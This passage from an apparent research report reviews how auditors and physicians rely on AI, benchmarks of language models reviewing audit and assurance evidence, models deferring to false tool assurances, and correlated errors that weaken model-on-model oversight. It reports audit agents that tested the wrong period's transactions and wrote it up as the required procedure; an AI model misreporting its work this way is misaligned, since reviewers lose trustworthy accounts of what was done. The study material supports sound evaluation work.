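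Some evidence from ordinary practice is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found that a classifier could barely tell them apart. The paper concludes that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. However, a test on whole sets of notes could easily miss a few copied errors, which are what an auditor would care about.

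### Turning down good advice

The dermatologists made more errors by ignoring CORA than by trusting it. They kept 61 wrong answers after CORA gave the right one, and abandoned 17 right answers after it gave a wrong one. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have scored 87.5 per cent, about five points more than they did.

In a starker example from an earlier trial, physicians got almost no benefit from a language model that was better at diagnosis than they were. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had the model and conventional resources with physicians who had only the resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that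 could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

Later results are better on average. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with a language model outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the effects varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the models' suggestions significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

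Junior staff in an audit firm may therefore gain the most from a model, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. Senior staff could catch more of its mistakes but may disregard its advice.

### What experiments on auditors have found

The best-known study of auditors found that they gave less weight to evidence from a machine than to the same evidence from a person. Its working-paper version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, reports on 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms, who had about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a bank's audit, and the bank had to estimate how much of its lending it would not recover. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the bank had underestimated these losses and so overstated its earnings by $28 million.

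Half of the auditors read that the firm's in-house specialists had produced this evidence, and the other half read that its AI system had. The reports were identical. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. In one version the bank applied market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement.

When the bank used the uniform method, auditors proposed correcting its earnings by an average of $19.8 million if the evidence came from human specialists and $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the figures were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, and the difference was not significant. Auditors seem to have discounted the AI's evidence mainly when the bank's own method looked systematic, even though managers could choose inputs that made the result look better in both versions.

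The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears from the averages. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had answered questions about the set-up incorrectly. When those auditors were included, the interaction between the source of the evidence and the bank's method was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). Only 4 per cent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so they were reacting more to the idea of an AI system than to experience with one. The published version, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), again reports smaller adjustments when the contradictory evidence came from AI, particularly when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

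In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for auditors' aversion to AI that has little to do with the AI itself. They ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited through large firms in the Netherlands. The auditors considered a case in which a valuation specialist pointed out that management had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future earnings into a present value. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, but in some he had relied more heavily on AI.

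*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes an experiment in which auditors wrote about either their weakest or their strongest professional skills before reading a case. The weaknesses often included digital skills. Auditors who wrote about their weaknesses discounted a specialist's advice more when he relied on AI, and thought him less competent. This effect disappeared among those who wrote about their strengths. A second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commutes. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did.

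Peecher and colleagues interpret the discounting as self-protection by auditors whose firms keep telling them they need new skills. They stress that it made the auditors less sceptical of the client. The specialist had challenged management's figure, so auditors who dismissed him were more likely to accept that figure.

Reliance also depends on the type of algorithm. Jenny Ulla of the University of Illinois and Benjamin Commerford asked experienced auditors to evaluate a patent valuation, and asked people with business degrees, standing in for company managers, to estimate a patent's value. According to Gies Business' *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), both groups relied more on an algorithm that learns from new information than on a fixed one, mainly when the value was hard to estimate. This finding is about how much people trusted the algorithm, not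 whether their trust was justified. A learning algorithm may deserve more trust in a changing market, but it is also harder to check because its behaviour may have changed since the firm last tested it.

A fourth study shows how a tool can influence auditors without giving them wrong advice. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had overvalued one of its business units. The researchers planted errors and inconsistencies in the file that pointed to an overvaluation. They told some auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, and others that he thought they had not been sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

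Auditors who believed that the partner wanted less scepticism gave too much weight to evidence in his favour, but only if they also believed that their tool was sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference. The researchers attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of the tool spreads to other judgements. They also suggest that a better tool made auditors expect more approval for reaching the conclusion the client preferred. A firm that promotes its new model to its own staff could therefore make them more lenient.

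Much of the difference between physicians' apparent overreliance on AI and auditors' apparent distrust of it comes from how the researchers set up the experiments. The physicians received wrong advice, so the experiments could detect deference. In the studies by Commerford's and Peecher's teams, the AI supported a reasonable challenge to the client, so the only mistake those studies could detect was ignoring the AI. Neither team tested what auditors do when an AI wrongly reports that a control worked all year.

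The results may have a common cause. An auditor who discounts AI output that contradicts the client ends up agreeing with the client, and so does an auditor who accepts AI output that supports the client. If auditors tend to take whichever side means less conflict and less work, the same person could show algorithm aversion in one case and automation bias in another. None of these four studies tested both, but an experiment could do so by having the AI output support the client in half of the files and contradict the client in the rest.

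The four studies also have limited bearing on document review, because none of them had auditors work with a language model or gave them a full evidence file. Participants in the bank case read two short reports side by side and a summary of the dispute, and then proposed a number. They did not have to search hundreds of tickets for a problem that nobody had mentioned. The medical experiments have a similar limitation, since most randomised studies of language models have used written cases or structured tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A physician with a one-page case already has the relevant facts, whereas the payroll auditor has to notice that her file contains no contractors.

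### Why people rely too little or too much

Accountability is one possible reason for auditors' caution. An auditor has to justify her conclusion to a partner, and perhaps later to an inspector, and "the bank applied these market indices" is easier to defend than "our system disagreed". The bank experiment fits this account. Auditors in both groups agreed that their firm regarded the source of its evidence as credible, with average ratings of 5.9 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI. Both groups also thought better of the bank's evidence when its method was uniform, but this led to significantly smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest a simpler explanation, that auditors use the source as a shortcut when they are not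 thinking hard about the evidence. No experiment described here varied whether participants would have to answer for their decisions, so the role of accountability is still a guess.

People also react strongly to errors they can see. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites earlier research suggesting that people expect computers to be perfect, and so lose more confidence in a computer than in a person after the same mistake. In the mammogram experiment, by contrast, the first wrong suggestion came after ten correct ones in a row. Chanda's physicians never learned which of CORA's answers were wrong.

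Auditors can spot material a model has invented more easily than material it has left out. They may therefore become suspicious of its extracts, which they can check quickly, but more confident in its lists of problems with each month that nothing seems to go wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify independently, and that junior and non-specialist staff agree more often with incorrect output. Together, these findings are a concern for audit firms, because juniors do much of the reading and a model saves the most time on the conclusions that take longest to verify.

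Finally, people respond to what their supervisor rewards. Of the experiments here, only the one on tool sophistication varied this. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors weighed the evidence differently, but only if they believed that their tool was sophisticated. A partner who praises staff for finishing early could similarly influence how many of a model's findings they check, though the experiment did not test time pressure.

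### Deciding first and other remedies

People can defer to a model even with the most obvious safeguard, which is to reach their own conclusion before seeing the model's. The physicians in Chanda's study all did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

*From Tool to Teammate* tested the effect of order in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT. Some clinicians saw the AI's assessment before making their own, and others made their own first. In both cases the AI assessed the patient independently, then compared the two opinions in writing, noting where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant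 (p = 0.22).

This is hard to reconcile with the 20-point advantage for person-first review that follows from Siddique's formulas on a full schedule, but the conditions differ. Siddique assumed a model weaker than the person, and the order should matter less when the model is strong. In the trial, the written comparison also showed clinicians where they had departed from the AI, which may have offset some of the disadvantage of seeing its output first. The overall score does not separate out the cases that the AI got wrong. So far, deciding first has had almost no measured effect on average accuracy, and its effect on missed defects in a long file is unknown.

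An auditor who tells the model her conclusion may influence its answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this happens in medicine, with both good and bad results. An auditor who wants a second opinion should therefore leave her conclusion out of the prompt.

Apart from its effect on accuracy, deciding before seeing the model's answer leaves a record of people's own judgement. Chanda and colleagues needed their physicians' initial written answers to count the good ones that the physicians later abandoned. An audit firm could keep its staff's initial findings on a sample of seeded files and use them in the same way to find out whether staff were trusting the model too much or too little.

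Explanations have had mixed results. In a study of radiology cases, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an explanation of the model's reasoning helped physicians recognise and correct its errors. Bokov and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In the other, explanations generated by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. An explanation is useful when it gives readers something they can check and could find to be false, but one that merely sounds reasonable works like CORA's misleading citations.

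Warnings improved physicians' scores in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

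The two parts of the warning appeared together, so either could have produced the gain. The test also favoured the traffic light, because the researchers had put the errors in by hand and the three other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others may share it, and the light would then be green. A green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light, but the trial's overall score does not show how often this happened.

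There is less evidence that training helps. The 14-point loss in the 2025 trial in Pakistan occurred among physicians who had all taken the 20-hour course. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the loss, but it did not eliminate it.

Other remedies address auditors' tendency to rely too little on AI. Writing about one's strengths takes little effort and made auditors more receptive to AI-supported advice in Peecher's experiments. Letting auditors contribute their own input to an AI system can also increase their reliance on it, according to *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026), which cites later work by Commerford's team. Greater reliance is an improvement only when the AI is right. The specialist in Peecher's experiments gave sound advice in every version, so the experiments cannot show whether auditors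 who wrote about their strengths became better at judging AI-supported advice or just more trusting of it.

### Effects on the auditor's own skill

The experiments above test how people respond to a particular piece of advice. A firm also needs to know whether staff who hand part of the work to a model become worse at the rest, because junior auditors learn to judge evidence partly by doing the routine tasks that firms are most eager to automate.

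In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have designed two experiments. When they wrote their proposal, they knew of no evidence on how generative AI affects the quality of auditors' judgement. They predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation by leaving them with less control over the work, less chance to feel competent and less contact with colleagues. They expect less motivated auditors to examine the evidence less deeply, even in tasks where they have no AI.

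In the first experiment, junior auditors review a bank's loan-loss estimates, either alone or by documenting the output of a ChatGPT-type system that does most of the work. They then answer questions about their motivation. The second experiment begins the same way, preferably with more senior auditors, but everyone then does a new task about a different client without AI. Holmstrom and Peters plan to recruit 120 auditors for each experiment.

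The second task comes closer to real evidence review than the earlier experiments on auditors do. The file contains several pieces of information that participants can open, and the software records how long they spend on each. Some of the seeded problems are visible on the surface. Others appear only to someone who combines several pieces, such as the returns on one type of property and developments in the region where the client lends. If automation makes auditors less thorough, they should miss more of the second kind. (The missing contractors in the payroll file are a problem of that kind.)

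The experiment includes a possible remedy between the two tasks. Half of the auditors rank reasons for finding the work rewarding in itself, and the others rank something unrelated. If ranking those reasons helps mainly the auditors who used AI in the first task, this would support the idea that motivation is the cause.

Even a clear result would only show how using a model affects the next task in a session of 30 to 45 minutes. An auditor who is less careful for half an hour after using a model has lost some motivation, which a break or a different assignment might restore. But an auditor who has never matched leavers to tickets by hand may not know what a suspicious ticket looks like. To discover this, a firm would have to follow its recruits for several years and regularly test them, without the model, on files with planted errors.

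## Tests of language models as reviewers of assurance evidence

A firm can run the same files with planted defects through the model alone to measure the share of defects it misses. Very few studies have measured this share for assurance cases. Most have people rate how good the model's reviews look, or compare its objections with a list that people wrote earlier. Financial audits have better tests. In the best of these, the strongest model left errors in more than a third of the workpapers it reviewed.

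### Reviewing a whole assurance case

In November 2025 Yu and colleagues published what they describe as the first attempt to automate the review of assurance cases with language models. They took four review criteria from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw an assurance case as a diagram. A reviewer first checks that she can trace each claim to its evidence. She then looks for errors of form, such as circular arguments or claims without support. Third, she checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous. The last and hardest step is to judge whether the evidence is convincing and to search for defeaters.

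Yu and colleagues turned each criterion into a prompt that explained the notation, supplied the case as text and broke the review into steps. The model had to name the faulty element, describe the fault and suggest a repair, each in a fixed formula. For a claim labelled G3 in the case for an infusion pump, the first step would read: Issue(G3, "Overinfusion" is mitigated). These formulas set the format for reporting a fault but give the model little guidance on what counts as one.

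The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results describe earlier models, not current ones. The models reviewed four published cases, with and without the steps and a worked example, and produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

When the prompt gave only the criterion, the four models' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.6, where lower is better. With the steps and the worked example, they ranged from about 2.0 to 2.5, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. Part of this improvement was built in, because the steps required a description and a repair for every issue, and the scorer favored reviews that included them. With the best prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 1.2 for informativeness but a worse 2.7 for usefulness.

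None of these scores is a detection rate, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of defects to count against. They attribute this to confidentiality. But two of the cases did contain known faults of form. The pump case used the same label for different claims, and the case for a messaging server left some claims unsupported because its authors had run out of space. Counting how often the models reported these faults would have given a detection rate for at least one kind of defect. The paper reports only that the models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels and sometimes missed the unsupported claims.

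The pump case also produced a false alarm. Two of its claims share the label G3. The one about overinfusion has no support, while the one about underinfusion has plenty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the overinfusion claim as unsupported, but Gemini reported both. The models also raised objections about documents that the cases cited but the researchers had not supplied, which would have wasted the time of any reviewer who had those documents.

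The prompts also asked for an overall grade, and the four models agreed on it about as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that the models really disagreed, because there were only four cases and most grades fell near the middle of the scale. Still, a certifier could not have relied on any one grade.

### Asking only for defeaters

Other researchers have given models the narrower task of raising objections, known as defeaters. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. Most of the claims came from the assurance case for the system that protects the particle accelerator at the Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beams. The rest concerned whether a drone has enough battery charge for its mission. People had already written 123 defeaters for the two cases. GPT-3.5 fully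 matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed tended to challenge an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider described a device that monitors a particular signal, and the human analysts had asked whether it was the right signal to monitor. GPT-3.5's output did not include this question. The contractors missing from the payroll company's personnel list are the same kind of problem.

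When the researchers asked for more objections about the drone, GPT-3.5 produced five reasonable ones missing from their own list. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen. GPT-3.5 also produced far-fetched objections, for example about budgets, but the paper gives no count of them, so an analyst cannot tell how many poor objections she would have to read for each good one. A current model would probably match more of the list, but the paper's method would still not measure its false alarm rate.

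### What NASA's reviewers found lacking

A NASA review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works that proposed using language models to write assurance arguments, find defeaters or translate arguments into a formal language for further analysis. Only eight included any test of whether the proposal worked.

Four works quizzed the models with questions such as how many elements a goal structure has. Online manuals contain the answers, and someone can know the notation without being able to judge an argument. Six works, including the collider study, checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that these examples had appeared in print before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left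 out much of what real certification requires. Some studies compared models or prompts with one another, which can identify the best one but not show whether it is good enough. Graydon and Lehman found no evidence of an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any domain.

They also question how useful a matched defeater is. Some of the published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ways the system could fail. Engineers should already have found those in the ordinary safety analysis, so a model that lists them again may add nothing.

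Experiments should test the complete review process, including the people who supervise the language model, because supervising is a different task from reviewing and nobody knows how well people do it. They should also compare the model with a reviewer who uses a checklist of common patterns of objection. If models have absorbed these patterns from their training data, that reviewer might do just as well. Researchers should also measure the total cost of certification, since a model may save typing without saving much thinking.

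The sceptics' complaint about missing measurements has held up much better than their view that language models repeat patterns without regard for truth. That view is harder to defend now that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention in *Humanity's First Exam*. On measurements, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) examined 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 14 of them about assurance cases and defeaters, in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*. Their search ran to May 2026, and they still found mostly small or public examples, some of which may overlap with the models' training data.

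### Why an omission is harder to score than a contradiction

When documents contradict each other, the conflicting statements are both in the file. If a ticket gives an account's closing date as 3 April and the worksheet gives 3 March, a scorer can point to both dates and check whether the model reported them. But to identify an omission, such as contractors missing from the personnel list, the scorer needs something from outside the list, such as the directory of accounts or a rule about whom the list must cover.

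A model that writes that the personnel list may be incomplete has not necessarily detected that the contractors are missing. The same remark is true of almost any list, so a model could add it to every document and score well on omissions without helping anyone. In a real example from Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 generated the objection that the safety case for a self-driving system used the same test logs to support two claims, and that the logs might not be enough if they were not comprehensive. Yu and colleagues present this as a successful defeater, but the model did not establish whether the logs were comprehensive.

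It is also harder to write an answer key for omissions than for planted errors. A researcher who plants five wrong dates knows that there are at least five errors to find, and can check any other date that a model questions. But no key can list everything that might be missing, so an objection outside the key may be a false alarm or a real omission that the researcher missed. Gohar and Lutz had to decide which it was for the objection about birds after the fact. Confirming an omission also requires searching all the evidence, because a document that seems to be missing may be in another folder.

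Researchers could avoid much of this by taking a complete file, removing one item and showing the model the two versions separately. The model has found the gap only if it reports it in the incomplete version and not in the complete one. *FinVerBench* (2026) uses a similar design for numbers, with errors of known size in real company filings and unaltered filings to reveal false alarms. The closest equivalent for omissions is a set of computer programs with and without a necessary safety check, used in the study of deference described below.

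### Compliance files and financial audits

In *Testing Gen AI platforms*, Helen Pierpoint (2025), a technical manager at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, describes a small trial in which she gave Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 the accounts of an invented luxury retailer. She asked them to assess the risks and set a materiality threshold, the size above which an error matters to readers of the accounts. All three made mistakes in rounding percentages, and they proposed quite different thresholds. Auditing standards presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, but Copilot did not list revenue as a risk, although it had invented the company and its red flags. One chatbot treated a long relationship with the auditor as reassuring and overlooked the new finance director and the high turnover of finance staff. This was one person's judgement of one exercise with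 models that are now old, but it shows that a polished report can omit an obvious risk.

The payroll company's file most resembles the material in *ReCon* (2026), a benchmark in which models act as the lead auditor of a company's information security. Each model read policy evidence for 93 controls from an international standard and judged whether the company conformed to each one. The best of eight models reached a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent. This is the average of a model's accuracy on controls that conform and its accuracy on controls that do not, so a model that approved everything would score 50. Four of the eight scored below 60. The models were small enough for a firm to run on its own computers, which is useful when clients' files are confidential, but their results reveal little about what the strongest models can do.

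Several other recent benchmarks have the same limitation. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 900 financial documents for error detection, but the models it names, such as GPT-4o, are old or small. On *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which uses fraud cases from the enforcement records of the US securities regulator, models built for step-by-step reasoning were not consistently better than other models. The benchmark covered moderate-sized open models and a selection of others.

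The most informative test of current models is *FinancialAuditBench*, by Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026). Most of them work at Modus Audit, a company that supported the research. They generated audit files for six invented companies, averaging 179 documents each, and used statistics from real audits to keep the figures plausible. AI agents then had to complete 45 workpapers. Each workpaper had about ten checks and passed only if it met all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting 96 per cent of the checks but passing only 69 per cent of the workpapers. The weakest of the 11 models passed 28 per cent.

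A second set of 45 tasks more closely resembles review. Each model received workpapers that someone had already filled in, and had to correct any errors while leaving sound work alone. Of the 45 workpapers, 13 passed before review and 28 passed after Opus 5.5 reviewed them. The share of failed checks fell from 12.7 to 5.4 per cent, so the review removed a little over half of the errors that the checks could detect, net of any it introduced. All ten models tested raised the average, though some workpapers came out worse. The models may have detected more errors than these figures reflect, since they got no credit for noticing an error but correcting it wrongly.

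Auditors who read the failed work from the first set of tasks found some familiar faults. Agents looked at the most obvious document, did not find the detail they needed and concluded that it was unavailable, although a fuller log in the same file contained it. They relied on a report prepared by the client when the file also held a bank statement, which is better evidence. They also tended to close items that should have been left open. One procedure required a test of transactions after the year end, but the file contained none. Some agents tested transactions from the year itself and wrote up the result as if they had done the procedure.

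The scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the invented files were tidier than most real ones and a paper that passed might still contain errors that the checks did not cover. Typical agent runs took 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors estimated 2 to 12 hours for the same tasks. That estimate leaves out the time a senior colleague would need to check the result. The agents made checking harder by writing in fragments and explaining at length how they had reached an answer instead of what the evidence showed.

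### Right once and right every time

Huang and colleagues ran every model eight times on each of the 45 workpapers in the first set. Opus 5.5 passed 69 per cent of its runs, but it passed all eight on only 20 workpapers, or 44 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 came second, passing 66 per cent of its runs, and passed all eight on 14 workpapers.

If every run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success, Opus 5.5 would have passed all eight runs on only about 5 per cent of the workpapers (0.69 to the eighth power). The actual figure is much higher because the model handled some workpapers reliably and failed repeatedly on others. Running the model again to check its own work would therefore help a firm less than the average suggests, just as a second human reviewer helps less when both people struggle with the same difficult defects.

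Even on very easy questions, language models score lower when they must be right every time than on a single try. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find simple, in groups of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. The researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the results do not predict how a model would do on routine audit work. But an audit repeats simple steps many times, and a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would make about seven mistakes in comparing 240 pairs of dates.

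Questions with images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. This matters for auditors who give a model screenshots of closed accounts. One of the published questions was how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong.

If a person will check every workpaper, the single-try average gives an audit firm a fair idea of how much correction to expect. But a firm that wants to stop checking some kinds of work needs to know which kinds the model gets right every time.

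### Models that defer to a tool

A model reviewer often receives the output of other software along with the evidence. In the payroll file, this might be the compliance tool's statement that all leavers' accounts are closed. The experiments on auditors did not test what people do when a tool falsely reports something like this, but a study from October 2026 ran the equivalent test on language models.

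Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether functions in computer code contained a security vulnerability. The functions came in pairs, one with a known vulnerability and the other after its repair. The researchers' own analysis program supplied notes on which checks protected each risky operation and which were missing. They falsified some of these notes to state either that a vulnerable function had the missing check (a false assurance) or that a repaired function lacked the check it had gained (a false alarm). Anyone who read the function could refute either kind. For example, one false assurance cited a check on a number at line 12, but that line contained no such check. For comparison, the models also saw true notes about the same operations.

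One DeepSeek model found 75 per cent of the vulnerabilities when the notes were true and 64 per cent when they gave false assurances. It correctly cleared more of the repaired functions when the notes raised false alarms (79 per cent) than when they were true (67 per cent), apparently because the alarms led it to look for the check and find it.

Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted the verdict towards its own claim:

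asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses the vulnerable functions and the second uses the repaired ones. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would score zero. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four model set-ups, then wrote down their prediction and tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances shifted the new models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms shifted them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The asymmetry score averaged 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models. In four of the seven, false assurances significantly lowered the share of vulnerabilities found, by 13 to 19 points.

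The models' written answers suggest that this happens because a model searches for something when told it is missing but moves on when told it is present. The DeepSeek model disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked the same model to check each claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances, so it could usually find the problem but had not looked for it. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 cases and every false assurance in only 36, probably because one line of code can prove that a check exists, while proving that none exists means reading the whole function.

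Liu and Gao tried several remedies on this model.

| Remedy | Vulnerabilities found despite false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present each assurance as a claim to verify | 64% → 82%, but only 38% → 45% on new functions |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | Up 11 points, not significant |
| Print the cited line of code next to the note | No effect |
| Remove all assurances | No effect |
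| Let the model decide first, then show it the notes | Up 5 points, not significant |
| Check every note in a separate step and list the refuted ones | 59% → 72%, then 54% → 66% on new functions |

The first remedy looked excellent on the functions used to choose it but did worse on others. An audit firm that tunes its prompts on a few old files could easily overestimate how well they work in the same way. Printing the cited line did not help, even when that line contradicted the note. Some physicians similarly followed citations that did not support the answer. Removing the assurances also removed true ones that had been useful, and the share of vulnerabilities the model found fell by 10 points.

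Only the separate check still helped on new functions, and it did not worsen results when the notes were true. It doubles the number of calls to the model. For a second model, from Alibaba, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance. The evidence for this remedy is promising but thin, though the remedy is easy to apply to an audit. Before the model judges the leaver control, an auditor can ask it in a separate request to check each of the compliance tool's statements against the tickets.

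A tool's mistakes are accidental, but people can also write documents so as to influence a model that will read them.

The study has limits that matter for auditors. The models came from four Chinese companies and mostly ran with their reasoning switched off, so the strongest models might defer less. Liu and Gao also gave the models enough code to refute every false assurance, and in the main tests that code was at most 150 lines. A statement that all leavers' accounts are closed is harder to refute because the model would need the directory of accounts, which the payroll company did not put in the file.

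## Measurements of errors that language models share

Using a second model, preferably from another company, is an obvious precaution against the first model's blind spots, but models from different companies share many more errors than chance would produce. Researchers have measured this mostly on multiple-choice questions and short grading tasks, because these have answer keys. Applying the results to an audit file takes some care.

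### Why raw agreement misleads

The share of items on which two models agree depends mostly on how accurate they are. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so they agree on 82 per cent. Two models that answer at random would agree on 50 per cent. The accurate pair agrees more often, even though neither pair shares more errors than chance would produce.

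A measure called error consistency corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement (both right or both wrong) with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of the questions instead of 82, their error consistency would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals φ, the correlation in the formula for joint misses.

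Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses of error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers to a four-option question as agreement, and it ignores confidence. If one model gives two options 51 and 49 per cent and another gives them 49 and 51, the measure treats the models as disagreeing completely because their top answers differ, even though they are almost identical.

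Their own metric is CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Its observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities:

observed = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

The sum runs over the options o, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The expected agreement is:

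expected = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)·(average of 1/(number of options − 1))

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA then has the same form as before:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A CAPA of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a positive value means that their mistakes overlap. If two models each assign the right answer an average probability of 90 per cent on questions with four options, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. An observed agreement of 0.87 would then give a CAPA of 0.30.

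The second term assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. They rarely are, because multiple-choice questions often include one plausible mistake. Two models that independently choose that mistake would still raise the score, so some of the agreement CAPA detects comes from how the questions are written.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

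Tempting wrong answers cannot easily explain why some pairs of models agree more than others on the same questions. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Even after allowing for these factors, they found that pairs of more accurate models shared more errors.

Goel's team found the same trend with a different method. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. It rose only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Both studies date from 2025 and provide no direct evidence about today's strongest models. But if the trend has continued, a firm that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will have fewer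 errors overall, and the two models will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

### Judges that share the errors they grade

Shared errors also distort the marks that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key and marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

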